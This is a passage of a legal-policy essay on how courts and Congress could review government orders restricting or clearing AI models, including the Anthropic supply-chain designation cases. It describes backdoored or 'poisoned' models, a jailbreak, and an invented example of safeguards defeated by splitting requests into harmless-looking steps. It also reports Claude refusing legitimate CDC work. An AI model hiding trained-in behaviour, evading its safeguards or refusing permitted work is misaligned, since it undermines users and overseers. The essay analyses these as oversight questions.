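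A developer would have to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. It could redact passages to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it would have to describe and justify each redaction, keep the original for at least five years and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The public would then know what kind of information was missing, and an official could check whether the company had redacted something only because it was embarrassing.

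The bill is less clear about the yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own framework. One clause gives the Under Secretary only a redacted audit report, but the general rule on redactions seems to require a complete one. If the first clause applied, both the agency and a court reviewing its decision might lack the most important passages.

For the largest developers, the bill would add assessments by licensed outside organizations at least every six months. The assessors would have access to unredacted records and would have to disclose in their reports any material limits on what they could see. The lead assessor would certify that each report "does not omit any material information," which resembles the duty of candor in the surveillance court. An assessor with access to the company's systems is better placed to meet that obligation than a Justice Department lawyer who relies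 on an FBI agent's summary. The developer would receive each report at the same time as the government, so it could respond to the findings before officials acted on them.

Reports of serious safety incidents would stay more private. Developers would file them confidentially, normally within 72 hours, and only officials with a specific need to know could read them. State attorneys general could opt in to receive them. Congress would get an annual summary without company names or sensitive details, which it could use to spot trends but not to check a decision about a particular model.

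The July bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk." According to a summary by the legislative tracking service PolicyRisk, a provisional order could lapse after about 45 days, and a final one would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

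Under that definition, the government would have had to connect the Fable jailbreak to harm on a very large scale. The bill excludes information that people can already get from a source "other than a foundation model," a category that includes large general-purpose AI models. Of Anthropic's main defenses, the argument that the vulnerabilities were already public would therefore have helped, but the argument that GPT-5.5 could find them too would not have helped by itself.

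Unlike export law, the bill requires ordinary public rulemaking for its regulations. Under general administrative law, a developer could also challenge a final suspension in court on the agency's record, unless Congress provided otherwise. Customers like Legion could also bring a challenge, but they would have to show that the order had injured them and that the statute protected interests like theirs. Much of the record would be the developer's own secrets and the assessors' reports. The developer could read nearly all of that, while a customer's lawyers would need a protective order. Neither could automatically see classified intelligence.

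Slow court review would remain a problem. The Fable shutdown ended after 19 days, and a provisional order can last 45 days, so a similar suspension could again end before a judge decided anything. For courts to check such orders, the law would need to set a deadline for the first hearing as well as an expiry date for the order.

By December 2026 Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and two stronger proposals had appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the publication Transformer, reported that all three would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. Developers would then need a remedy if the agency never answered as well as if it refused, since either would keep the model off the market. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would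 place government evaluators inside AI companies. That should reduce disputes about what officials had seen, but a company would still need to know which of the evaluators' findings led to a restriction.

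## Two courts review the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

No judge ruled on the June export-control order, but two courts ruled on an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the government. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, excluding its Claude models from Pentagon systems. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. A trial judge in California ruled for the company on August 27, and a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government on September 25.

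In both cases, Anthropic's lawyers could read the government's reasons and answer them, which nobody can do for the target of a surveillance order. Their answers disproved an important factual claim. But the outcome also depended on deference, a court's practice of accepting an agency's judgment unless it is clearly unreasonable or unlawful.

### The contract dispute

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her August ruling. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that restricted some uses. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous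 warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI made possible in mass surveillance.

On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company.

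On March 2, the next business day, a Pentagon official finished a memo explaining the risk. Hegseth made the formal designations on March 3.

### Two statutes and two courts

Congress passed the older statute, Section 3252 of Title 10, in 2010 because it feared that suppliers might plant malicious code or other defects in military systems. Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from a 2018 act and gives a similar power to the heads of other agencies as well. Under both, the official must find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available." The main differences are:

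| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology, or extract data |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require advance notice | Advance notice and a chance to respond, unless the need is urgent |
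| Where the supplier can sue | A federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas explained that Section 1327 of Title 41 allows only that court to hear challenges under Section 4713. No such rule covers Section 3252, so Anthropic challenged its designation under that section in California, under the Administrative Procedure Act. It filed both cases on March 9.

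Section 1327 also requires the government to file the administrative record and give the supplier the unclassified parts that no privilege or other law protects. The government can submit classified information to the judges ex parte and in camera. The section does not provide for a special advocate or cleared counsel, so a supplier could lose because of evidence that nobody on its side has read.

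### Whether either court saw secret evidence

The government does not appear to have used this power against Anthropic. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists filings in the Washington case through August 26, none of them classified, sealed or ex parte. Anthropic's four-volume appendix of evidence is available through a public archive, and Katsas cited it when describing how Claude works. In California, the government put its entire administrative record on the public docket.

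The Pentagon at first kept its reasons from the company. Its March 4 letter included the conclusions the law required, but not the memo behind them. Anthropic (2026) stated in its brief to the appeals court that it did not receive the Section 4713 determination until March 19, ten days after it sued. The government later argued that Section 3252 allowed it to limit disclosure. Lin found no evidence that concerns about sensitive information had prevented the government from notifying the company.

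### The claim that Anthropic could shut Claude down

The Pentagon justified the Section 3252 designation solely with a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. He also wrote that the model could contain "hidden biases or backdoors," the latter being concealed ways for Anthropic to gain access.

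As Lin pointed out, nothing in the administrative record explained how Anthropic could do this. The company submitted sworn statements from its chief science officer and its head of public-sector work, who described how the Pentagon gets a new model:

1. Anthropic trains the model and provides it to the Pentagon or a contractor.
2. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test it, using prompts that resemble the intended work, before they approve it.
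3. Once the model is running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or turn it off.
4. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which goes through the same tests. The Pentagon decides when to install it.

On March 17, Michael swore it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation, but the government soon retreated from that claim. In a second declaration a week later, Michael discussed only the risk from model updates. The government's lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern," and they did not dispute Anthropic's account of its technical limits.

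Other claims also looked weaker after the government explained them. Michael had written that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain." He was referring to a meeting at which, by his account, the company said the Pentagon would have to call it for permission to make an exception to a red line. That could still be a serious problem in an emergency, but it is different from approving military operations in general. Michael also complained in the memo that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. He was referring to a comment one unnamed executive made to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object.

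A judge who heard only from the government could have noticed that the memo didn't explain how Anthropic would shut Claude down. The judge might then have asked Michael, but he was still defending the claim under oath two weeks after the designation. To learn that the claim was wrong, the judge needed information from someone who knew how Anthropic delivered its models. An independent technical expert might also have provided it, but would have needed to know the Pentagon's specific arrangements.

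### Getting the correction into the record

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, judges normally consider only the administrative record, which did not include Anthropic's sworn statements. The government argued that the company should have sent its technical explanation to the Pentagon rather than the court. Lin replied that Anthropic could not have done so because it did not learn the basis for the designation until after it sued.

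Lin considered the statement from Anthropic's head of public-sector work as background on the technology, which the government's record did not cover. The government relied on the same statement for its description of the Pentagon's testing. The government also added two of Michael's later declarations to the record, so both sides needed evidence produced after the decision in order to explain it.

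The judge wrote that the statement was helpful but not necessary to the conclusion under the Act. The rule could matter more if the agency's file contained a technical account that was detailed and plausible but wrong. A company that cannot see such a file before the decision needs a chance to add its answer afterward.

### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

Lin held that the designation did not fit Section 3252. In her reading, Congress was concerned with covert acts by an adversary, such as hacking or planting malicious code. Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms, and the government had no "articulable basis" for suspecting that the company would commit sabotage.

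The Pentagon had also skipped steps meant to make officials think before using this power. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but the record contained no discussion of any, and his notices to Congress left out the required explanation. Pentagon regulations called for a risk assessment from the Under Secretary for Intelligence, but it came from Michael.

Much of the remaining evidence had little to do with how Claude works. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. In his memo, Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason its risk level had risen. Yet on March 4, two days after the memo's date, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin also found that before acting, the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance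 to respond, partly because the company could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding about its technology.

Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but found no basis for the Section 3252 designation even with "maximum deference." The government won on Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and on claims against some of the agencies. Lin also left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier.

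### Relying on a supplier the Pentagon does not trust

Even if Anthropic had no hidden off switch, the government could still argue that a new version of Claude might arrive "poisoned," meaning that the company had trained it to behave in ways the Pentagon did not want and might not detect. In California, the government argued that Anthropic could do this secretly to enforce its own moral and policy judgments, whatever the contract allowed.

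This concern has some technical merit. Testers can try only a sample of the situations a model will face. A model might help plan supply routes in a thousand exercises and then refuse in an unusual operation that nobody tested. Someone could also hide such behavior by training the model to show it only in rare circumstances. The buyer therefore has to trust the supplier to some extent. Anthropic openly trains Claude to follow a set of principles.

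Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential system. He agreed with Lin that invoking national security must not end judicial review.

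The argument is weaker as a reason for singling out Anthropic. According to Lin, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the only difference it identified was trust. Its main evidence that Anthropic could not be trusted was that the company had openly argued with the Pentagon. A company planning secret sabotage would have had more reason to accept the contract and stay quiet. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

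Lin also thought the Pentagon could have used its ordinary purchasing powers to remove Claude. The government answered that this would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. That is a reasonable concern, since the Pentagon does not choose every tool its contractors use. But the memo had not mentioned it, and Lin noted that existing regulations could also exclude subcontractors.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

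On April 8, Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while they considered the case, but they agreed to hear it quickly. They thought the financial risk to one company was relatively contained, and they were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

At the May 19 hearing, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, disputed the theory that the company could "pull the plug" on Claude during a strike. According to Courthouse News, he called it factually incorrect and argued that the only remaining possibility was undetectable limits in future models, which the Pentagon could address when deciding whether to buy them. Dunbar also agreed with Henderson's remark that the designation was an overreach.

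Removing the shutdown theory did not satisfy the other two judges. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quoted Katsas as saying "the model is still unpredictable" and Rao as calling it "a fundamental black box."

In September, Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit majority's opinion, which found "ample support" for the designation. Its summary of the evidence relied on points that did not require Anthropic to have access to a running model:

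- The company acknowledged that it built restrictions into Claude to stop it from performing certain tasks.
- Those restrictions had blocked requests from government users more than once.
- A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work as needed.

The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It found the procedure fair because the Pentagon had promptly notified the company and then let it contest the decision. Henderson dissented.

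The courts disagreed partly about what the same events meant. Lin had discussed a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident suggests that a setting needed changing, but an official could also take it as proof that Claude sometimes refuses legitimate government work.

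The courts also disagreed about how much the contract mattered. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a term. Lin had inferred from the government's argument that accepting the term would not have prevented the designation, since the Pentagon feared secret changes regardless of its contractual rights. If that was its real fear, Anthropic's refusal is a less convincing explanation for the designation.

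### How the law and deference affected the result

The wording of Section 4713 helped the government, which did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. The phrase "otherwise manipulate" can also cover more than hidden sabotage. If it covers a restriction that a company openly trains into its model, the statute could reach other AI developers, since they also train their models to refuse some requests. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the majority had used a dictionary for key parts of its ruling and that Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

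Deference helped the government where uncertainty remained. Katsas concluded that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job. Under that approach, Anthropic could lose even if it proved that it had no way to shut down Claude, because it could not prove that every future model would behave as the Pentagon wanted, something no AI developer could easily do.

Judges have good reasons to show some deference, since they have little experience of running military operations and officials may have to act before they can be sure of a danger. But those reasons apply better to deciding how much risk to accept than to deciding whether a supplier can access a model, because Anthropic knew more about that access than Hegseth did.

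An opposing lawyer can be useful even when the court defers to the government. Anthropic's lawyers forced the government to abandon its most alarming claim, so the judges could consider a narrower and more realistic risk. The lawyers also gave the public a clearer idea of what the Pentagon was worried about. But whether an opposing lawyer changes the result also depends on how much evidence the law requires and how strictly judges review it.

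### Limits of the comparison

The two courts applied different statutes and may have had different evidence, so comparing the cases does not isolate the effect of deference. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic told the appeals court in June that it had received the Pentagon's decision on whether to reconsider the designation. The judges combined the case with a second petition later that month and took further written arguments. Judges can also read similar facts differently, as the split within the Washington panel shows.

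Anthropic was an unusually strong opponent. It could call on its own senior scientists, and it had a strong financial reason to fight because it estimated that the measures challenged in California could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. In Washington, fifteen outside groups filed briefs supporting the company, including former judges, retired military officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google. A small supplier that was right about its technology might be unable to afford two lawsuits.

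The lack of secret evidence is an equally important limit. Anthropic could find the mistake in Michael's memo because it eventually received the memo. If the same claim had been in a classified annex under Section 1327, the company could have explained its technology in general terms but might not have known which claim to answer. The cases show what a well-informed opponent can do with an open record, so they don't test how effectively a special advocate could challenge secret evidence.

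### When the supplier gets to answer

The timing of notice also affects what an opponent can accomplish. Lin compared Anthropic's case with Hesai's, which the D.C. Circuit had decided on August 18. The Pentagon had publicly labeled Hesai a "Chinese military company." The appeals court required the government to tell such a company about the proposed label, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing, unless the government could show a particular need for urgency.

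Section 4713 has a similar exception for urgent cases, and the majority in Anthropic's case accepted notice after the fact. A later response can still correct a mistake, but the supplier may already have lost contracts. Officials may also find it harder to change their minds after announcing a decision. Lin noted that Hegseth had called his decision "final" on February 27, before Michael had written the memo.

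### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel's ruling put American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that former defense secretary Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request.

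The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) assessed the company's chances in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* Morse thought the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample for a prediction.

In California, the government had appealed Lin's March 26 order, which blocked the measures while the case continued. Both sides then asked the appeals court there to wait for the ruling from Washington. The August decision would need a separate appeal.

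Lin's ruling prevents the government from enforcing the wider ban across federal agencies or Hegseth's order that contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own supply chain, including work by subcontractors.

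## Whether a secret court or cleared advocates could check AI decisions

Anthropic could answer the Pentagon's case because it eventually received the government's reasons. A future decision about an AI model may rest on classified intelligence or a rival's trade secrets that the government will not show the developer. Congress could send such cases to a special court modeled on the surveillance court, or leave them in ordinary courts and let security-cleared lawyers read the secret evidence.

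Nobody appears to have proposed a FISA-style court for the government's decisions about AI companies, so the idea is mostly an analogy. The nearest proposals address other problems. A plan in Lawfare would have AI companies set up internal courts to decide how their models should interpret ambiguous rules. Under S. 4402, a U.S. Senate bill, the presiding judges of the surveillance court and the Court of Review would receive a report on the AI that agencies use with FISA data.

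### Deeks on the government's own use of AI

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, studies how secrecy and AI together weaken oversight. Her 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*, is about AI that national security agencies use themselves, such as software that looks for possible targets in drone footage. Outsiders cannot see how agencies make classified decisions, and the officials making those decisions often cannot tell why an AI system recommended something. Deeks explains in a Just Security essay based on the book, also titled *The Double Black Box*, that this makes it harder to tell whether a decision was lawful and who was responsible for a mistake.

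Deeks relies mainly on checks other than judges. In a March 2026 lecture summarized in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos 2026), she pointed out that courts have to wait for someone to bring a case and then usually defer to the government on national security. She suggested a law, modeled partly on the rules for covert action, that would require the president to approve high-risk uses of AI. She also hoped that foreign allies and technology companies would act as informal checks, because they sometimes learn what agencies are doing and have something the agencies need.

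Others would give the job to different institutions. O'Keefe (2026) proposes in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that the executive branch need Congress's approval before it deploys advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* favors an independent board like the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which can read classified files without waiting for a lawsuit.

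Deeks does think the surveillance court would ask about an AI system's training data, parameters and error rates if the government used the system in an application to monitor someone. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, doubts that it would, but suggests that Congress could require the government to disclose this information. Patel also proposes that the court examine AI during its Section 702 reviews.

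Knowing an AI system's error rates could change a judge's decision. Suppose an agency runs a system on the records of 100,000 people, ten of whom are spies. The system flags nine of the spies and 1 percent of everyone else. That is about 1,009 people, fewer than 1 percent of whom are spies. A judge who knew only that the system caught 90 percent of spies might take a flag as strong evidence, even though it would be very weak by itself.

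In these proposals, the government uses the AI. When the government instead restricts or clears a company's model, the company has its own knowledge and interests, so different people may be missing from the hearing.

### Congress has copied the surveillance court before

In 1996 Congress created the Alien Terrorist Removal Court to deport noncitizens suspected of terrorism without revealing classified evidence. The Chief Justice chooses its five judges from the federal trial courts. They serve five-year terms, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Alien Terrorist Removal Court* describes as renewable. All the current judges have also served on the surveillance court.

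The government applies in secret, and one judge decides whether there is probable cause. If there is, the court holds a public hearing, but the judge can consider classified evidence in private. The suspect normally receives an unclassified summary of that evidence, which must be good enough to allow a defense. Permanent residents are also entitled to a security-cleared lawyer who can read and challenge the secret evidence. The lawyer faces a fine or at least ten years in prison for revealing the evidence to the client.

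The Justice Department did not use the court for 30 years, although it considered at least 100 cases for it. *The Rip Van Winkle Court* (Beck and Hughes, 2026) describes several possible reasons. Prosecutors could usually bring criminal charges instead, and the court's procedures were complicated. A former senior official also said that a judge would reject a summary that was too vague, but a clear one could reveal the secret.

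The first case began on July 15, 2026, against Nazira Haji Zada, an Afghan woman living in Texas as a permanent resident. The government accused her of supporting a planned mass shooting. Chief Judge Joan Ericksen heard the government's lawyers the next day and asked for more information. In *239. The Alien Terrorist Removal Court*, Vladeck took the judge's request as a sign that the court would not automatically approve what the government asked for.

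Beck (2026), in *Dispatch*, describes the public hearing on July 30. One of Haji Zada's two lawyers told Ericksen that the government had indicated it would not share the classified evidence with them. One of the lawyers already had a security clearance. Ericksen said she would presume that they could see the evidence and would need a "pretty strong reason" to decide otherwise.

On August 20, Haji Zada agreed to be deported. According to NPR's *Alien Terrorist Removal Court deports legal US resident to Afghanistan* (2026), her lawyers had objected in court filings that they were not allowed to review the evidence. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Attorney General submits first case ever to Alien Terrorist Removal Court* (2026) notes that, because she agreed, challenges to the court's constitutionality would have to wait for another case.

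One case that ended by agreement is little evidence of how the court would usually work. But it shows that a statutory right to a cleared lawyer is not enough if the government can delay access. The client may give up while waiting, especially a person in custody or a company losing money every day.

### Arguments for and against a special court

The case for a special AI court depends on four supposed advantages: expertise, security, speed and consistency.

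Judges who regularly heard AI cases would learn how developers test models and which technical claims to doubt. A judge without that knowledge may simply trust the agency. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) quotes Justice John Paul Stevens as saying, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency," during deliberations over a technical environmental case.

But an AI court might have too few cases to build much expertise. The June export-control order and the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic led to only a handful of lawsuits. AI also changes so quickly that what a judge learned in one case could be out of date by the next. And if the government was the only party in most cases, the judges would learn about AI mainly from the government. An independent expert could bring current knowledge to an ordinary court, so its judges wouldn't have to build expertise over many cases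 or rely mainly on the government for it.

A special court would have secure rooms and staff used to handling secrets, which would help if a file contained working instructions for a cyberattack. But ordinary federal courts already handle classified evidence in criminal cases under the Classified Information Procedures Act. When Ericksen was deciding how the removal court would handle secrets, she planned to follow that act's approach.

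Secrecy can also make a weak decision look legitimate. Defenders of the telephone-records program could point to judges' repeated approvals, even though no opponent had argued against it before those judges. An AI company might tell customers that a federal judge had approved its model, and the customers would not know what evidence the judge had seen.

The removal court held its first hearing one day after the government applied. It could move that quickly largely because it did not have to give Haji Zada the file or time to answer. Ordinary courts can also act fairly quickly. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued.

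Two courts reached opposite results on similar facts about Anthropic, so consistency is a concern. But Congress can address this by sending all cases of one kind to an existing appeals court, as it did for designations under Section 4713. A special court can also be consistently wrong, as the telephone-records program suggests.

Narrow courts also hear from the same few litigants repeatedly. An AI court would mostly hear from a few agencies and a few large developers, all with good reason to influence its rules over many cases. People harmed by AI would appear once, if at all. Congress created the Commerce Court in 1910 to review decisions about railroads and abolished it in 1913, after critics accused it of favoring the railroad companies.

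The Constitution also limits federal courts to deciding "cases" and "controversies," which normally means disputes between opposing sides. Warrants are a long-standing exception. Approving a commercial product is less like issuing a warrant, so a court that did this when everyone present agreed would have a less certain legal basis.

If a secret court restricted a model without giving its developer a summary of the case or a chance to respond, the developer would have a strong argument that the procedure was unconstitutional. The government generally has to give people notice and a chance to respond before it takes away their liberty or property. Judges do allow some secret evidence. The Daily Journal cites *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), in which a federal appeals court upheld its limited use to keep people on the No Fly List, but those people had received summaries and could respond.

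### The developer already knows about the order

The surveillance court excludes targets mainly to preserve surprise, a reason that does not apply when a company has to carry out the order itself. The need to hide particular facts from the company can justify withholding part of the file or showing it only to cleared lawyers, but not excluding the company from the whole hearing.

The one exception is when officials suspect that a developer has falsified its safety tests, because warning it could give employees time to delete the evidence. A judge could then issue an ordinary search warrant ex parte, or secretly order a cloud provider to preserve the records. Once investigators had secured the evidence, the developer could take part in any hearing about restricting its model.

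Excluding the developer would also remove the party most likely to notice a technical mistake. In the California case over the Pentagon's designation, the government's lawyer admitted at a hearing to knowing of no evidence contradicting Anthropic's account of its access to Claude, according to Mondaq's *The Orwell Card*.

### When the agency and the developer agree

The comparison with the surveillance court is much stronger when a developer wants to release a risky model and the agency wants to allow it. The people the model might harm do not know about the decision, just as a surveillance target does not know about an application. The developer takes part, but it has no reason to present evidence against its own product.

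An agency can have good reasons to favor releasing an AI model. It may want to use the model to defend its own networks, or to help American companies compete with Chinese ones. But those benefits could make officials less curious about the risks. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* objects that a review system is not independent if the government designs it with the companies under review.

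A company's presence may help very little. The telephone companies that never contested the orders for their customers' records lost little by complying, and the customers who might have objected to the orders did not know about them.

### Four ways to hold a hearing

Congress could choose among at least four designs for reviewing a decision about AI. A judge could decide alone, with advice from an amicus, or after hearing a special advocate. The fourth option is an ordinary court in which the developer's own cleared lawyers read the file and the judge appoints a neutral technical expert.

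Federal judges can already appoint their own experts. In an AI case, the expert's most useful task would often be to repeat a disputed test. The expert would need the same version of the model, with the same settings and safeguards, and the exact prompts the original testers used. The judge may have to order the developer to keep a copy of that version, because companies regularly update and retire their models.

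In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) identify seven things that AI companies usually have and their opponents lack: the model, its data, internal documents, records of its use, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. Courts often refuse to correct this imbalance. Cen and colleagues examined 24 proceedings in which parties disputed access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyzes DNA evidence, and found that judges declined to order disclosure in 21.

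Their paper also shows why a written description of software may not be enough. After a judge ordered the release of the code for FST, a similar DNA program, an audit found that the program ignored certain data. The documentation had not made this clear, and ignoring the data turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

However, Cen and colleagues argue that one form of access can often replace another. A developer that will not hand over its model could instead let the expert use it under supervision, with enough computing power and the records needed to interpret the results.

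The expert also needs control over the test results. In *The New York Times*' copyright lawsuit, OpenAI provided two virtual machines on which the plaintiffs could search its training data. Partway through, all the plaintiffs' programs and search results on one machine disappeared, and each side blamed the other. A court's expert could avoid such a dispute by keeping separate copies.

### Invented example: a rival's secret report

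Suppose an AI company called Marlow sells a model with a filter that blocks requests for hacking tools. A rival tells the Commerce Department in a confidential report that it got past Marlow's safeguards in 40 out of 50 attempts and obtained working attack code. The department orders Marlow to withdraw the model for 30 days. The department classifies its own assessment, and the rival insists that its prompts are trade secrets.

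The government has not noticed that the rival tested an early version of the model. Only a few business customers can use that version, and it does not have the filter.

A judge sitting alone could ask whether anyone had repeated the tests and refuse to uphold the order until someone did. But a judge worried about cyberattacks who trusted the department might well let a 30-day order stand, and nothing in the file would lead the judge to ask about the missing filter.

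A technically trained amicus would probably notice that the report did not identify the model's version. But the judge would first have to appoint the amicus and, if the rules matched the surveillance court's, include the reliability of the tests among the issues for the amicus to address. Without access to the model, the amicus could raise a doubt but not settle it.

Before reading the report, a special advocate could talk to Marlow's engineers, who might say when the company added the filter. The advocate could later compare that date with the date of the rival's tests. If the engineers had not mentioned the filter, the advocate could ask the judge for permission to find out which versions customers were using that month. The question would reveal almost nothing about the rival's prompts. Marlow would also have detailed records to check, so this advocate would have an easier job than one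 whose client has to remember where they were years ago.

In an ordinary court, Marlow's cleared lawyers could read the report and get the model's history from its engineers. The court's expert could run the 50 prompts on both the early and public versions without showing the prompts to Marlow. If the attack worked 39 times on the early version and twice on the public one, the judge could limit the order to the early version.

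The new test would correct the department's mistake, but it would not show that the public version was safe. Two failures in 50 is a rate of 4 percent. If each attempt independently had a 4 percent chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have about an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.96⁵⁰). The department could reasonably argue that this was still too dangerous.

In reply, Marlow could ask the expert to run the same prompts on competing models. If the rival's product failed about as often, the department would have to explain why it had restricted only Marlow's. The result would then depend on the legal standard and how much the judge deferred to the department.

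The timetable would matter as much as the design, because if the case took more than 30 days, the order would expire before Marlow could win. Congress could require the government to give the lawyers the file within two days and the judge to hold a hearing within ten, which would leave about a week for testing.

### Invented example: a secret clearance

In another invented example, an AI company called Denby wants to release a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. An agency tests it in secret and finds that its safeguards fail in 6 of 200 attempts. The agency wants to use the model to find weaknesses in its own systems, and Denby wants to launch before a competitor does. They agree that the risk is acceptable, and the agency clears the model without announcing its decision.

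The agency's summary of the tests leaves out an experiment by one of its evaluators. When the evaluator split a forbidden request into small, harmless-looking steps, the safeguards failed in 70 out of 100 attempts.

The ordinary court, which offered Marlow the most protection, would probably do nothing here. Denby has no reason to sue, and its cleared lawyers would defend the clearance. A hospital that feared an attack would not know about the decision. Even if it found out, it probably could not challenge the decision, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges generally cannot review an agency's choice not to take enforcement action. The hospital might be able to sue Denby, but only after an attack.

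The other three designs would help only if Congress required a judge to approve the clearance. A judge sitting alone would hear from two well-prepared parties and might mistake their agreement for proof that the evidence was sound. The judge could ask whether the summary left anything out, but, as with the Carter Page applications, the official who answered might not know everything in the agency's files.

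An amicus could ask for the complete test results, but whether they did would depend largely on their instructions. An amicus who aimed to give neutral advice, as some of the surveillance court's amici do, might conclude from the summary that Denby's model was safe enough. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the amicus to make the best case against release and giving them access to all the test records.

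A special advocate would have to oppose the clearance without a particular person to represent. Congress would need to make the public the client. That would make the role similar to the permanent public advocate Congress rejected for the surveillance court, and would raise the same doubts about appeals.

But the advocate would not need a client's explanation, because the crucial evidence is in the agency's files. An advocate with the right to read raw test results and interview evaluators would have a good chance of finding the missing experiment, and a technical expert could then repeat it.

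### How the four designs compare

The table assumes that each design follows the nearest existing practice. Congress could improve any of them, for example by giving an amicus or special advocate technical staff.

| | Judge alone | Amicus | Special advocate | Ordinary court with cleared counsel and expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who opposes the agency | Nobody | The amicus, but only if the amicus disagrees | The advocate | The developer, unless it agrees with the agency |
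| Access to the file | What the agency submits | What the judge considers relevant | The secret file | The secret file, if the government shares it |
| Ability to rerun tests | Only by asking the agency | None without staff and equipment | None without staff and equipment | Yes, if the expert can use the model |
| Independence of appointment | Chief Justice assigns the judge | Court chooses the amicus | Attorney General appoints, usually following the excluded party's choice | Developer chooses its lawyers, government clears them, judge chooses the expert |
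| Time to a remedy | Days | Usually weeks | Often months | Days or weeks for a temporary order, months for a final ruling |
| Published reasons | Only significant legal rulings, after government review | Only significant legal rulings, after government review | Public judgment, with a secret one if needed | Public opinion, with redactions if needed |

Lawyers' access to classified material is the weakest part of the ordinary-court design. The government decides who receives a clearance, so it can slow a case by delaying that decision. At Haji Zada's first hearing, one of her two lawyers was still waiting for a clearance.

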